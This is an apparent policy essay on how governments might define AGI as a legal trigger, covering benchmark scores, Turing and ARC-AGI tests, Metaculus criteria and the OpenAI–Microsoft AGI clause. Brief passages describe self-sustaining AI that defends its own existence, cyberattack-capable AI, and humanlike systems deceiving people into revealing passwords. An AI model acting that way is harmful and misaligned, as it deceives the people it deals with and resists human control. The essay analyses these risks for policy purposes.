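- Cyberwarfare AI could design and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, such as energy grids.
- Self-sustaining AI could operate indefinitely without people, acquire resources and defend its own existence.
- Recursive AI could do all the work of AI research and development and so create much more advanced systems without human input.
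- Replacement AI could do almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks, which would make human labor economically obsolete.

They also keep AGI apart from commercial success, pointing out that the iPhone earned billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

None of these five systems would need an AGI score of 100 percent. A recursive AI might have no hearing, and none of the ten domains covers programming or hacking, the skills a cyberwarfare AI would most need. GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity matters whatever its AGI score. A system could also score 100 percent and still be unable to design a pathogen, because the science questions are at the level of advanced high school courses. Replacement AI would need physical skills, which the definition excludes by design.

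This separation answers the complaint that the definition misses the main dangers, since Hendrycks and colleagues never intended it to cover them. It also weakens the case for using the definition in a defense trigger, because a government worried about pandemics or power grids could base its trigger directly on an AI's ability to cause a pandemic or attack a grid.

### What a defense planner would learn

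This family of definitions comes closer than the other three to giving officials something they can measure. The tasks are public, many have numerical pass marks, and a company's claim alone does not establish a score of 100 percent. A gradual score would also let officials follow progress over several years instead of waiting for a single declaration. However, the family's results on the six tests are mixed.

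This definition is *observable* only to people who can use the model for some time, since the memory tests involve days of experience and others require sound, video and control of a mouse. A rival's military laboratory would not allow such access. The definition does better on being *agreed* than the others so far, but not as well as readers might expect from its single score. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to produce different estimates, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment seems reasonable. Some items, such as whether a voice sounds natural, are matters of taste. The examples are in English and some are about American culture, so a Chinese system might lose points for reasons unrelated to its abilities. Using the phrase "well-educated adult" doesn't ensure agreement either. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they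 outperform such an adult on many tasks, and it failed under this definition even though the claim and the definition use the same standard.

The score is not reliably *early enough*, because a system could become dangerous at 60 percent, and it is not *tied to a specific danger or action*. It is only partly *hard to game*. The private puzzles help, and testers can rephrase questions to catch memorized answers, but many of the pass marks refer to public benchmarks that developers can train for. Lowering the score on purpose would be even easier, since a company could leave out the audio features and lose up to ten points without making the model any worse at hacking. The definition also does not require a decision *by a named body*, though a statute could appoint one.

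If a statute set the threshold for AGI at 90 percent, a model at 89 percent could cross it by earning the two points for visual reasoning. A model gets both points or neither, and to earn them it must score above 80 percent on each of five benchmarks, one of which tests whether it can read an analog clock. A model at 89 percent that had already passed the other four could therefore meet the legal definition of AGI by passing the clock benchmark.

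The same two points could come from long-term memory, and the total would still be 91. A model earns one point for remembering a user's preferences and corrections after a week, and one for carrying out a multi-step procedure it learned days before. A system with these abilities might keep track of a target's computer network throughout a long hacking campaign, and an intelligence agency would want to know about it.

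A dangerous change might also leave the total score unchanged. A model gets full marks for science if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, so one that already knew physics and chemistry would gain no marks by mastering biology. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a successor that proved a famous conjecture could not score higher in that domain.

A planner would therefore learn little from the move to 91 without seeing the profile, and would often also need the smaller scores within each domain. Some of those scores could be useful warnings. For example, a rule could require a developer to notify a named agency when a model first earned five of the ten points for long-term memory storage. That condition would be testable and have a clear reason behind it, and the agency would not have to decide whether the model was AGI.

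## Definitions by tests of human parity

To score 100 percent on the ten-domain test, a system has to pass many separate tasks, but an older way of defining human-level AI requires only one. Someone names a task that people can do and machines can't, and AGI arrives when a machine does it. This appeals to people drafting laws because a machine passes a test on a specific date. Machines have now passed several of the best-known tests, so we can work out when a law based on each would have taken effect.

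### The imitation game

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning.

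Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game much as Turing described it. Each participant chatted with a person and an AI system simultaneously for five minutes, then decided which was human. The experiment was preregistered and run on two separate populations. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants took it for the human 73 percent of the time, so they did worse than if they had guessed. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, was chosen as the human 56 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from 50 percent.

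The two baseline systems did much worse. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a user's statements into questions, won 23 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o won 21 percent. GPT-4o could write software and pass professional exams, so a test on which it does no better than ELIZA does not measure general ability. The persona instructions probably explain much of the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

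An earlier experiment shows that the pass mark is also disputable. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had each participant talk to a single partner, either a person or a machine. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time and real people 67 percent of the time. GPT-4 passes if the rule is that interrogators can do no better than chance, but fails if the machine has to seem human as often as people do. The three-player design avoids this problem because an interrogator who judges the machine to be human also judges the person to be the machine. The 2024 study also found that style and social and emotional cues influenced participants' judgments more than intelligence as people usually think of it.

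### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019. He argued that skill at a task proves little about a machine's intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns something new. On this view, a chess program that has played millions of games against itself may be less intelligent than a child who learns the rules in an afternoon. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the benchmark, follows Chollet by defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

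Versions 1 and 2 consist of puzzles on colored grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Version 2's puzzles are harder and often combine several rules.

Version 3 replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. At each step the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a list of legal actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people seeing the game for the first time. A score of 100 percent means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

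Counting actions makes it harder to win by brute force, which had some success on a preview of version 3. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that used no training and kept a map of which actions led where. It solved a median of 30 of the preview's 52 levels, far more than agents built on the leading language models.

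| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Early scores | Below 20% until 2024 | 3% (o3) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| First models above 85% | o3, December 2024 (87.5%) | By mid-2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol, 92.5%) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (99.9%, with OpenAI's software) |
| Time it lasted | About five years | Little more than a year | Under six months |

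The foundation's competition for outside teams took longer to produce a winner on version 2 because entries must run offline with limited computing power. The best entry in 2025 scored 24 percent. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 percent in December 2026 and that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25 percent.

The foundation has never accepted a high score as proof of AGI. When OpenAI's o3 beat version 1, Chollet wrote that passing the benchmark did not amount to AGI and that he did not think o3 had reached it, since the model still failed some very easy puzzles. In March 2026, the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) called the new version the only benchmark of its kind that AI had not saturated. When Astra saturated it that September, Greg Kamradt of the foundation told OpenAI that the model had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". *GPT-6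 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the foundation still did not consider this proof of AGI, because the games are bounded and predictable while the real world is open-ended. The foundation plans to launch version 4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### One model, two scores

On the day OpenAI launched Astra, the foundation published two scores for it on version 3. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9 percent with an adapter for OpenAI's own system. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. OpenAI's adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

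Astra's score depended more on the choice of software than on the model's reasoning effort. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its result at maximum effort in the standard harness. Many reports also compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. With both models in the standard harness, the scores were 62.7 and 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

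OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect for GPT-5.6 in July. Zeng and colleagues went further, using software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test them and plan with them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13 percent to 95 percent, though they reran games with low scores and kept the better result. A model released before Astra was apparently already able to beat at least the public games, but nobody had elicited that ability.

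A law with a threshold of 85 percent on version 3 would therefore have taken effect in September 2026 if it counted scores from the adapter. If it counted only scores from the standard harness, it would still not have taken effect in December, when Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score at 81.2 percent. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the adapter score is more relevant for judging danger because OpenAI's customers can use the same settings.

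### Two attempts to write the criteria down

Like a trigger, a question about AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus must describe AGI in terms that let somebody rule, years later, that it has arrived. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), which opened in January 2020, requires a single system to meet four conditions, all of which a typical college-educated person should find easy.

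| Condition | Status |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test in 2025, which may not count |
| Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to | Met by GPT-3, on Mollick's count |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages | Met by GPT-4, on Mollick's count |
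| Explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Not yet met, on Mollick's count |

The count comes from Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who went through the list in February 2026 and thought only the Atari game was left, according to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*. Forecasters were more cautious. Their estimated date for the whole question was October 2027 in autumn 2025 and had moved only to September 2027 by July 2026, according to Metaculus.

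Their caution probably owes something to the Turing test condition. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this was the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one in which somebody actively tries to make the machine fail. The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest last held in 2019, so Metaculus's administrators had to interpret what would have won it. They looked at old transcripts, in which judges had put Winograd schemas to the chatbots. That suggests a tougher test than a five-minute chat with an ordinary participant, so Jones and Bergen's result may not be enough to meet the condition.

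The question could stay open long after a model is able to meet the Atari condition, because no laboratory gains much from having its best model play a forty-year-old game under these exact rules. A laboratory that wanted to meet the conditions could also train for them. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity*, a forum comment, points out that someone could fine-tune a model such as GPT-5 on SAT questions, Winograd schemas and the game. The result would be a single system, as the question requires, but no more general than before.

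A companion question about the first "general" AI system, without the "weakly", has stricter conditions, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces:

- The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges whom the organizers have told to unmask it.
- Given suitable robotic hardware and ordinary instructions, it must assemble a model Ferrari at one-eighth scale, or something equivalent.
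- It must average at least 90 percent on a large set of exam questions that Dan Hendrycks and others compiled.
- It must solve at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

In March 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected an AI system to pass these tests in September 2032. Assembling a model Ferrari is a good test of robotics, but an AI system could write excellent cyberweapons for years while the question stayed open because no robot could assemble the car. Some people still think the question is too easy. In a tiny Manifold prediction market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put the chance at 76 percent that the market's author would not feel comfortable describing the system that passed as AGI.

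The question's rules for deciding may be more useful to a drafter than its conditions. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the forecasting site Manifold, gives three routes to a decision, and whichever comes first is final. A system can demonstrate everything on the list, its developers can make a confident and credible statement that it could, or a committee can decide by majority vote. The developers' route avoids the need to run the Ferrari test, but in a statute it would let a company trigger government action by issuing a press release. OpenAI's claim about Astra would not have been enough, because the company spoke of the onset of AGI and did not say that Astra met these conditions. The rules also date AGI from the first public description of the system, which makes sense for scoring forecasts but would not work for a secret program.

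### Coffee, college and money

Other proposed tests are closer to daily life. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which requires finding the coffee maker, mugs and water. Ben Goertzel proposed that a robot enroll at a university and earn a degree. Mustafa Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 to see whether it can turn it into $1 million.

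The coffee test is hard to fake, but it would exclude any system without a body. Some people want to exclude such systems. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a personal website that tracks progress toward AGI, requires AGI to be able to act on the physical world. A defense ministry should not require this, because a system can hack without a body.

### Whether the goalposts moved

Chess was a popular mark of machine intelligence until Deep Blue beat the world champion. The Turing test was another for decades, but when GPT-4.5 passed it, few governments or researchers concluded that AGI had arrived. ARC-AGI has gone through the same cycle three times in two years.

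Some people see this as bad faith. The consultancy Forrester says that in August 2025 it wrote down its own criteria, which require software to teach itself new skills, collaborate and build its own tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* concludes that today's systems qualify, and accuses others of "moving the goalposts of AGI out toward superintelligence". Forrester deserves credit for writing its criteria down in advance, but "collaborate" is loose enough to fit much existing software.

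Skeptics sometimes committed to a test that AI later passed. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post, offered that score as evidence against AGI arriving very soon. It recommended the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 leaderboards as the best measure of progress its author knew. The leading models have since scored above 90 percent on both. The post included a caveat about what solving ARC-AGI-2 would mean, but anyone who found the 3 percent score persuasive should have changed their mind at least somewhat.

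The other reading is that the tests never measured general intelligence in machines. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the longtime AI critic Gary Marcus calls Astra's result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expects the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. A test can fail in this way because one strong ability in a machine doesn't imply the others, as GPT-5's uneven profile showed. In the 2026 competition, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for version 2, more than ten times the score of o3, which was far more capable otherwise.

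A drafter who has gone through this history might find no contradiction between the two readings, but they apply to different people.

Skeptics who treated a low score as evidence against AGI moved the goalposts if they then ignored a high one, but Chollet did not. In December 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise new tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, a high score closes one gap, and the foundation looks for another. This makes sense for research, but no official could use it to date the arrival of AGI, because failing to think of a new task doesn't prove that none exists.

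A statute could keep the standard for AGI from shifting by specifying one test. If Congress had required in 2023 that the National Security Council meet as soon as an AI passed a three-player Turing test, the council would have met in the spring of 2025 because a chatbot could pass as human in casual conversation. Its members would reasonably have been unsure how to respond.

### Parity tests as triggers

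These definitions have the advantage of producing a public event, so officials would not have to weigh ten domain scores or wait for employment statistics. Outsiders run the tests, and the foundation measures its human baseline on real people and released its Astra results on launch day. The tests are therefore *observable*, though only for models that a developer submits. A public test result may be enough to trigger a mild action, such as a briefing to Congress.

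These definitions do worst on being *agreed*. No other family has such a clear event with so little agreement about what it means. Nobody disputes that Astra scored 99.9 percent with the adapter, but the test's makers, OpenAI, and Marcus drew different conclusions from the result.

The tests also don't reliably trigger action early enough. When OpenAI disclosed its hacking incident in July 2026, the best verified score on version 3 was 7.8 percent. A trigger based on version 3 would have come too late for that incident, while one based on the Turing test would have come more than a year before it, for reasons unrelated to the incident.

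Most of the tests are not tied to a specific danger or action, but the Turing test could be if a drafter stopped treating it as a test for AGI. Jones and Bergen warned in 2024 that deception by AI systems may go undetected. A system that people mistake for a human 73 percent of the time could run fake accounts or persuade an employee to reveal a password, and an agency that counters foreign influence would have a clear reason to act.

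The ARC tests use private puzzles and games, which make it fairly hard to inflate a score. But a company could easily lower its score on purpose by running its model with less helpful software or, in a Turing test, by leaving out the persona instructions.

The Metaculus question about general AI does better than any other definition so far at providing for a decision *by a named body*. Its committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses in good faith. That is enough to settle a forecast, but a government would need a body that a rival, a court and the company concerned had some reason to believe.

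## Who decides that AGI has arrived

The Metaculus committee will only settle a forecast, but billions of dollars once depended on the same question for OpenAI and Microsoft. From 2019 to 2026, agreements between the two limited what Microsoft would get once OpenAI had built AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. They rewrote the arrangement several times and then dropped AGI as a condition, a little over four months before OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

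### A license for everything short of AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In the announcement, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI said it planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that even then the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

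The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defined AGI in almost the same words as the charter, but as a single "system". That wording probably ruled out counting a collection of specialized products as AGI, though the definition was otherwise as vague as the charter's.

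The Information reports that a clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft let OpenAI's board cut off Microsoft's access if the board judged that the technology had reached AGI. OpenAI got Microsoft's money and computers without giving up the technology it cared about most. Microsoft got early access to everything else, and its executives had few reservations about the clause because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

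The clause let one party decide, by a vague standard, whether AGI had arrived, even though that party stood to gain from saying yes. This mattered more as Microsoft's investment grew. Quartz (2026) lists further investments of $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified in court that the company had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported.

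### A definition in dollars

In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement had a stricter definition. In the passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, or about $100 billion. The maximum existed because OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, at 100 times the original investment for the first group. The Decoder describes the profit condition as an addition to the older requirement that AGI outperform humans at most valuable work.

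The reports don't specify who would have certified that OpenAI had met the condition. The change mainly protected Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. OpenAI presumably accepted it as one of the terms for getting Microsoft's $10 billion. It is unclear whether the condition alone determined Microsoft's access, because a source also told The Information that Microsoft would have access to whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

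Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but the reported wording required only the *ability* to generate them. Before a new model had earned anything, OpenAI could have argued that it was able to generate $100 billion in profits, and the companies would then have been arguing about a forecast.

The threshold may also have been rising. In a January 2023 memo that came up at the trial, Microsoft's president projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion invested. A footnote showed that figure increasing by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would roughly double it in four years. If the definition of AGI was tied to the investors' maximum profits, the bar for AGI would also have risen each year, for reasons unrelated to AI.

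The clause affected both companies even though OpenAI never invoked it. According to a press report summarized by OODA Loop, OpenAI executives, including Sam Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted anyone could reach it. Microsoft wanted the clause removed. In June 2025, The Decoder reported that Microsoft was withholding approval of OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company. Fortune (2025) called the negotiations, which took nearly a year, the main obstacle to that plan. An official with the power to declare AGI could have similar leverage over a company without ever using that power.

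### The expert panel

Under new terms the companies announced on October 28, 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). This fixed the main weakness of the original clause, which let OpenAI decide alone.

The companies also made less depend on whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, and could now pursue AGI alone or with others. But if the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep through 2030, and OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft.

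The revenue share alone gave the companies opposite interests. A news report, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, puts it at 20 percent. If the agreement covered $50 billion a year in OpenAI revenue, each year's delay in verifying AGI would have been worth $10 billion to Microsoft.

The companies did not publish the panel's criteria. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that they also had not named the members or explained what they meant by AGI. They may have agreed on these points privately, which would be enough for a contract between two companies, but outsiders could not judge whether the panel was likely to be strict, or even independent. The US government's secret constants caused a similar problem in the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests.

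The panel could act only after OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. It could reject a false claim, but the published terms gave nobody a way to start a review if OpenAI built AGI without declaring it. That gap was tolerable in this contract because OpenAI mostly stood to gain from a declaration and Microsoft from the lack of one. For a defense ministry, undeclared AGI is more dangerous than a false declaration.

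On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, and issued a joint statement with Microsoft. OpenAI (2026) states that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it "remains the same". OpenAI could therefore still declare that it had achieved AGI, and the panel could still verify the claim. The joint statement also publicly confirmed that Microsoft kept its exclusive license and that it approved of OpenAI's deal with Amazon.

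Readers of the statement could not tell whether the unchanged definition was the one from 2019, the one about profits, or something new. The October restructuring had removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, so a definition based on maximum profits would have lacked a figure unless the lawyers had set one.

Amazon's plan to invest $50 billion in OpenAI added another complication. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that part of the investment could depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. Declaring AGI might then have released money from Amazon while ending payments to Microsoft. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), but took no legal action. Both Microsoft and OpenAI were finding it harder to accept an exclusive license with no known end date.

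### Dates instead of AGI

The agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft concluded that the AGI clause was gone, and Brockman later confirmed that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| License to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
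| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Sales through other cloud providers | Restricted until AGI | Allowed for all products |
| Who had to judge whether AGI had arrived | OpenAI, then the panel | Nobody |

Microsoft gave up exclusivity but no longer risked losing its income from OpenAI if AGI was declared. OpenAI could sell through any cloud provider, and its payments to Microsoft were capped, at $38 billion according to GeekWire, citing The Information. At a 20 percent revenue share, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue, which an accountant can verify without judging whether AGI has arrived.

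Microsoft and OpenAI could drop AGI as a trigger because neither had needed it for its own sake. Microsoft wanted a secure supply of technology, OpenAI wanted its independence, and both could get most of that from dates and amounts of money. Anyone drafting a government trigger should also ask what AGI is a proxy for.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Discussing whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters "I think it might be about this model," and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

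A reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration. According to an account from The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He had also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, with Microsoft's revenue at stake. In September, Brockman could express the same belief without triggering a panel review.

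Altman had been much less enthusiastic only days before, telling a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026). The Decoder notes that he had already called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before OpenAI signed a contract that depended on the term. Nadella had also been dismissive of companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone.

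Even a rule requiring a report whenever a leading developer publicly claims to have built AGI would be hard to apply, as remarks by OpenAI's Greg Brockman show. He said "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*), but he presented this as his own view and told people to decide for themselves, so an official would have had trouble determining OpenAI's position that week. The drafter could require a signed statement from the chief executive, but then a company could avoid the rule by keeping its claims informal.

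Siegler thought the declaration was flippant and that OpenAI was using AGI as a marketing term because it had nothing to lose. He thought another detail from the launch was potentially far more important: earlier models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training.

None of the government contact with Astra that Constantin describes depended on the claim that it was AGI. Brockman said the US government had reviewed the model and asked for no changes. That review was voluntary and came before the launch, so his announcement cannot have prompted it. The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, whatever its developer calls it. OpenAI had already delayed the release and restricted access because of Astra's cybersecurity abilities.

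### A panel of real experts

The companies' panel never had to rule on a model, so nobody knows how it would have worked. The reactions to Astra suggest that ruling would have been difficult. Musser interviewed three people who could plausibly have served on the panel, and they disagreed about what Astra lacked, or whether it lacked anything.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates generality from performance, as Google DeepMind's levels do, so he can count even early, barely articulate language models as AGI. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig argued that models were already AGI because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. He now suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. This isn't true of people, who can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera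 y Arcas replies that language and reasoning aren't so cleanly divided in language models.

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks today's systems do not qualify as AGI. In his view, a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. It would read far less than people do and learn better from it. Because his objection is about efficiency, more high scores achieved with more data and computing power would not answer it.

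Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, used Astra and found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark. He also called the human level "an arbitrary point", which makes it an odd choice for a legal threshold.

If these three had formed the panel, they would probably have rejected a declaration about Astra by two votes to one. Replacing Bach with Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen or David Danks could have reversed the result, because the four argued in a Nature commentary early in 2026 that human-level AI already existed. Replacing him with Shane Legg of Google DeepMind presumably would not have, because Legg doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's definition. Whoever appointed the panel could therefore have largely determined its finding without putting improper pressure on anyone.

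The experts disagree more about what AGI means than about what Astra can do. A panel with written criteria could set aside its members' preferred definitions and check whether a model had passed, for example, the ten-domain test. It would then be much harder to sway the result by choosing the members, but whoever wrote the criteria would have most of the power.

Finding neutral members would be difficult too. Agüera y Arcas and Legg both work for Google, which competes with OpenAI, and many of the people who understand frontier models best work, or hope to work, for the companies that build them. A government could draw on university researchers and its own testers, but it would have to make sure they had access to the models.

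### Reasons to declare, and reasons not to

A developer usually knows its own model best and can test it first, but the credibility of its declaration that AGI has arrived depends on what it gains by making one. While the license was in force, a declaration by OpenAI would have been suspect because OpenAI stood to recover its technology. By September 2026 that incentive had gone, but OpenAI could still gain publicity and had little to lose if people disagreed. If a declaration had automatically placed Astra's weights in government custody, Brockman would have been much less likely to say "I think we're there", and his statement would have been much stronger evidence of AGI.

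A government trigger could also change how companies behave. A company that feared state control might split a capable system into several lesser products so that none of them counted as AGI. Developers can also wait until the end of a project to set the criteria. The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" then.

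Officials don't share in the profits, and a statute could give them access to private models and secret intelligence. But they have other interests. A president who wants emergency powers may be quick to declare that AGI has arrived, and one who fears a market panic or a confrontation with China may be slow to. An agency whose budget depends on the threat also has a stake in the decision, as Microsoft did.

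Courts may not correct mistaken official findings about AGI. Musk's lawsuit put AGI near the center of a trial because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. The Information reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless reassured jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and kept both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks. The issue was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). A judge reviewing an official finding of AGI might likewise avoid the technical question and ask only whether the official had the authority to decide and followed the required procedure. The statute's procedure would then protect people better than its definition of AGI would.

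The October panel is still the best starting point for such a procedure, because it separated the party making the claim from the people checking it. A drafter could add a way to begin without the developer. A hypothetical clause might read:

> The panel shall examine a system at the request of its developer, the Director of National Intelligence or either congressional intelligence committee. It shall publish its criteria in advance and report its finding to the President within 30 days. The President shall decide what action to take.

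This version would cover a domestic company that kept quiet about reaching AGI, provided someone in government had reason to suspect it. It also separates the experts' finding from the decision to act, so members could vote on whether AGI had arrived without worrying that their answer might start a war.

### Where the contract is a poor guide

OpenAI and Microsoft both agreed to the panel, and either could have taken the other to court. A rival government would not have agreed to an American panel, so officials would have to judge from intelligence reports whether AGI had arrived, without the developer's cooperation.

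A mistake would also be harder for a government to reverse. If the companies' panel had wrongly verified AGI, Microsoft would have lost revenue, but the two companies could have compensated each other later. They did renegotiate whenever the terms became inconvenient. A government that sabotaged a foreign data center because of a mistaken finding could not undo the damage by amending an agreement.

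In one respect, the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI makes AGI look like a worse trigger than it is. OpenAI had strong reasons to push for a declaration of AGI and Microsoft to contest it, so almost any vague term would have caused a dispute. Officials deciding only whether to hold a briefing have less reason to disagree.

A state can only partly adopt the companies' eventual solution. The companies could replace the AGI trigger with the years 2030 and 2032 because they were dividing up income and rights, but a dangerous system might arrive before any date that Congress chose. Fixed dates do work well for mild actions. Congress could require an assessment of the leading models every six months, and the assessors could start work without anyone declaring that AGI had arrived.

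## How US laws and orders have defined AGI

Congress has passed one law that assigns officials work on AGI, and it sets fixed dates for that work. Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy, requires senior Pentagon officials to meet quarterly and to report by January 31, 2027. The section mentions AGI several times without defining it. Other official texts from 2024 to 2026 define AGI or superintelligence, but so differently that one text's definition of AGI is harder to meet than another's definition of superintelligence.

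### A Manhattan Project with no agreed finish

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on how economic ties with China affect national security. In its November 2024 annual report, it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to race to AGI. Under the proposal, the executive branch could sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI-related orders a DX rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act, so suppliers would have to fill them ahead of other orders.

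The Commission defines AGI as systems that are as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first standard by matching an ordinary person in each domain, but the second requires it to beat the best person at everything, which most people would call superintelligence. A program could therefore meet the first standard years before the second.

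This would have mattered mainly at the end of the program, since spending would have begun when Congress approved it, whatever AI could do at the time. An AGI program has no equivalent of the first bomb test, so its managers would have had to choose between the two halves of their own definition. A contractor whose payment depended on that choice would have had the same reasons to argue over it as OpenAI and Microsoft.

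### From Senator Rounds's bill to Section 1535

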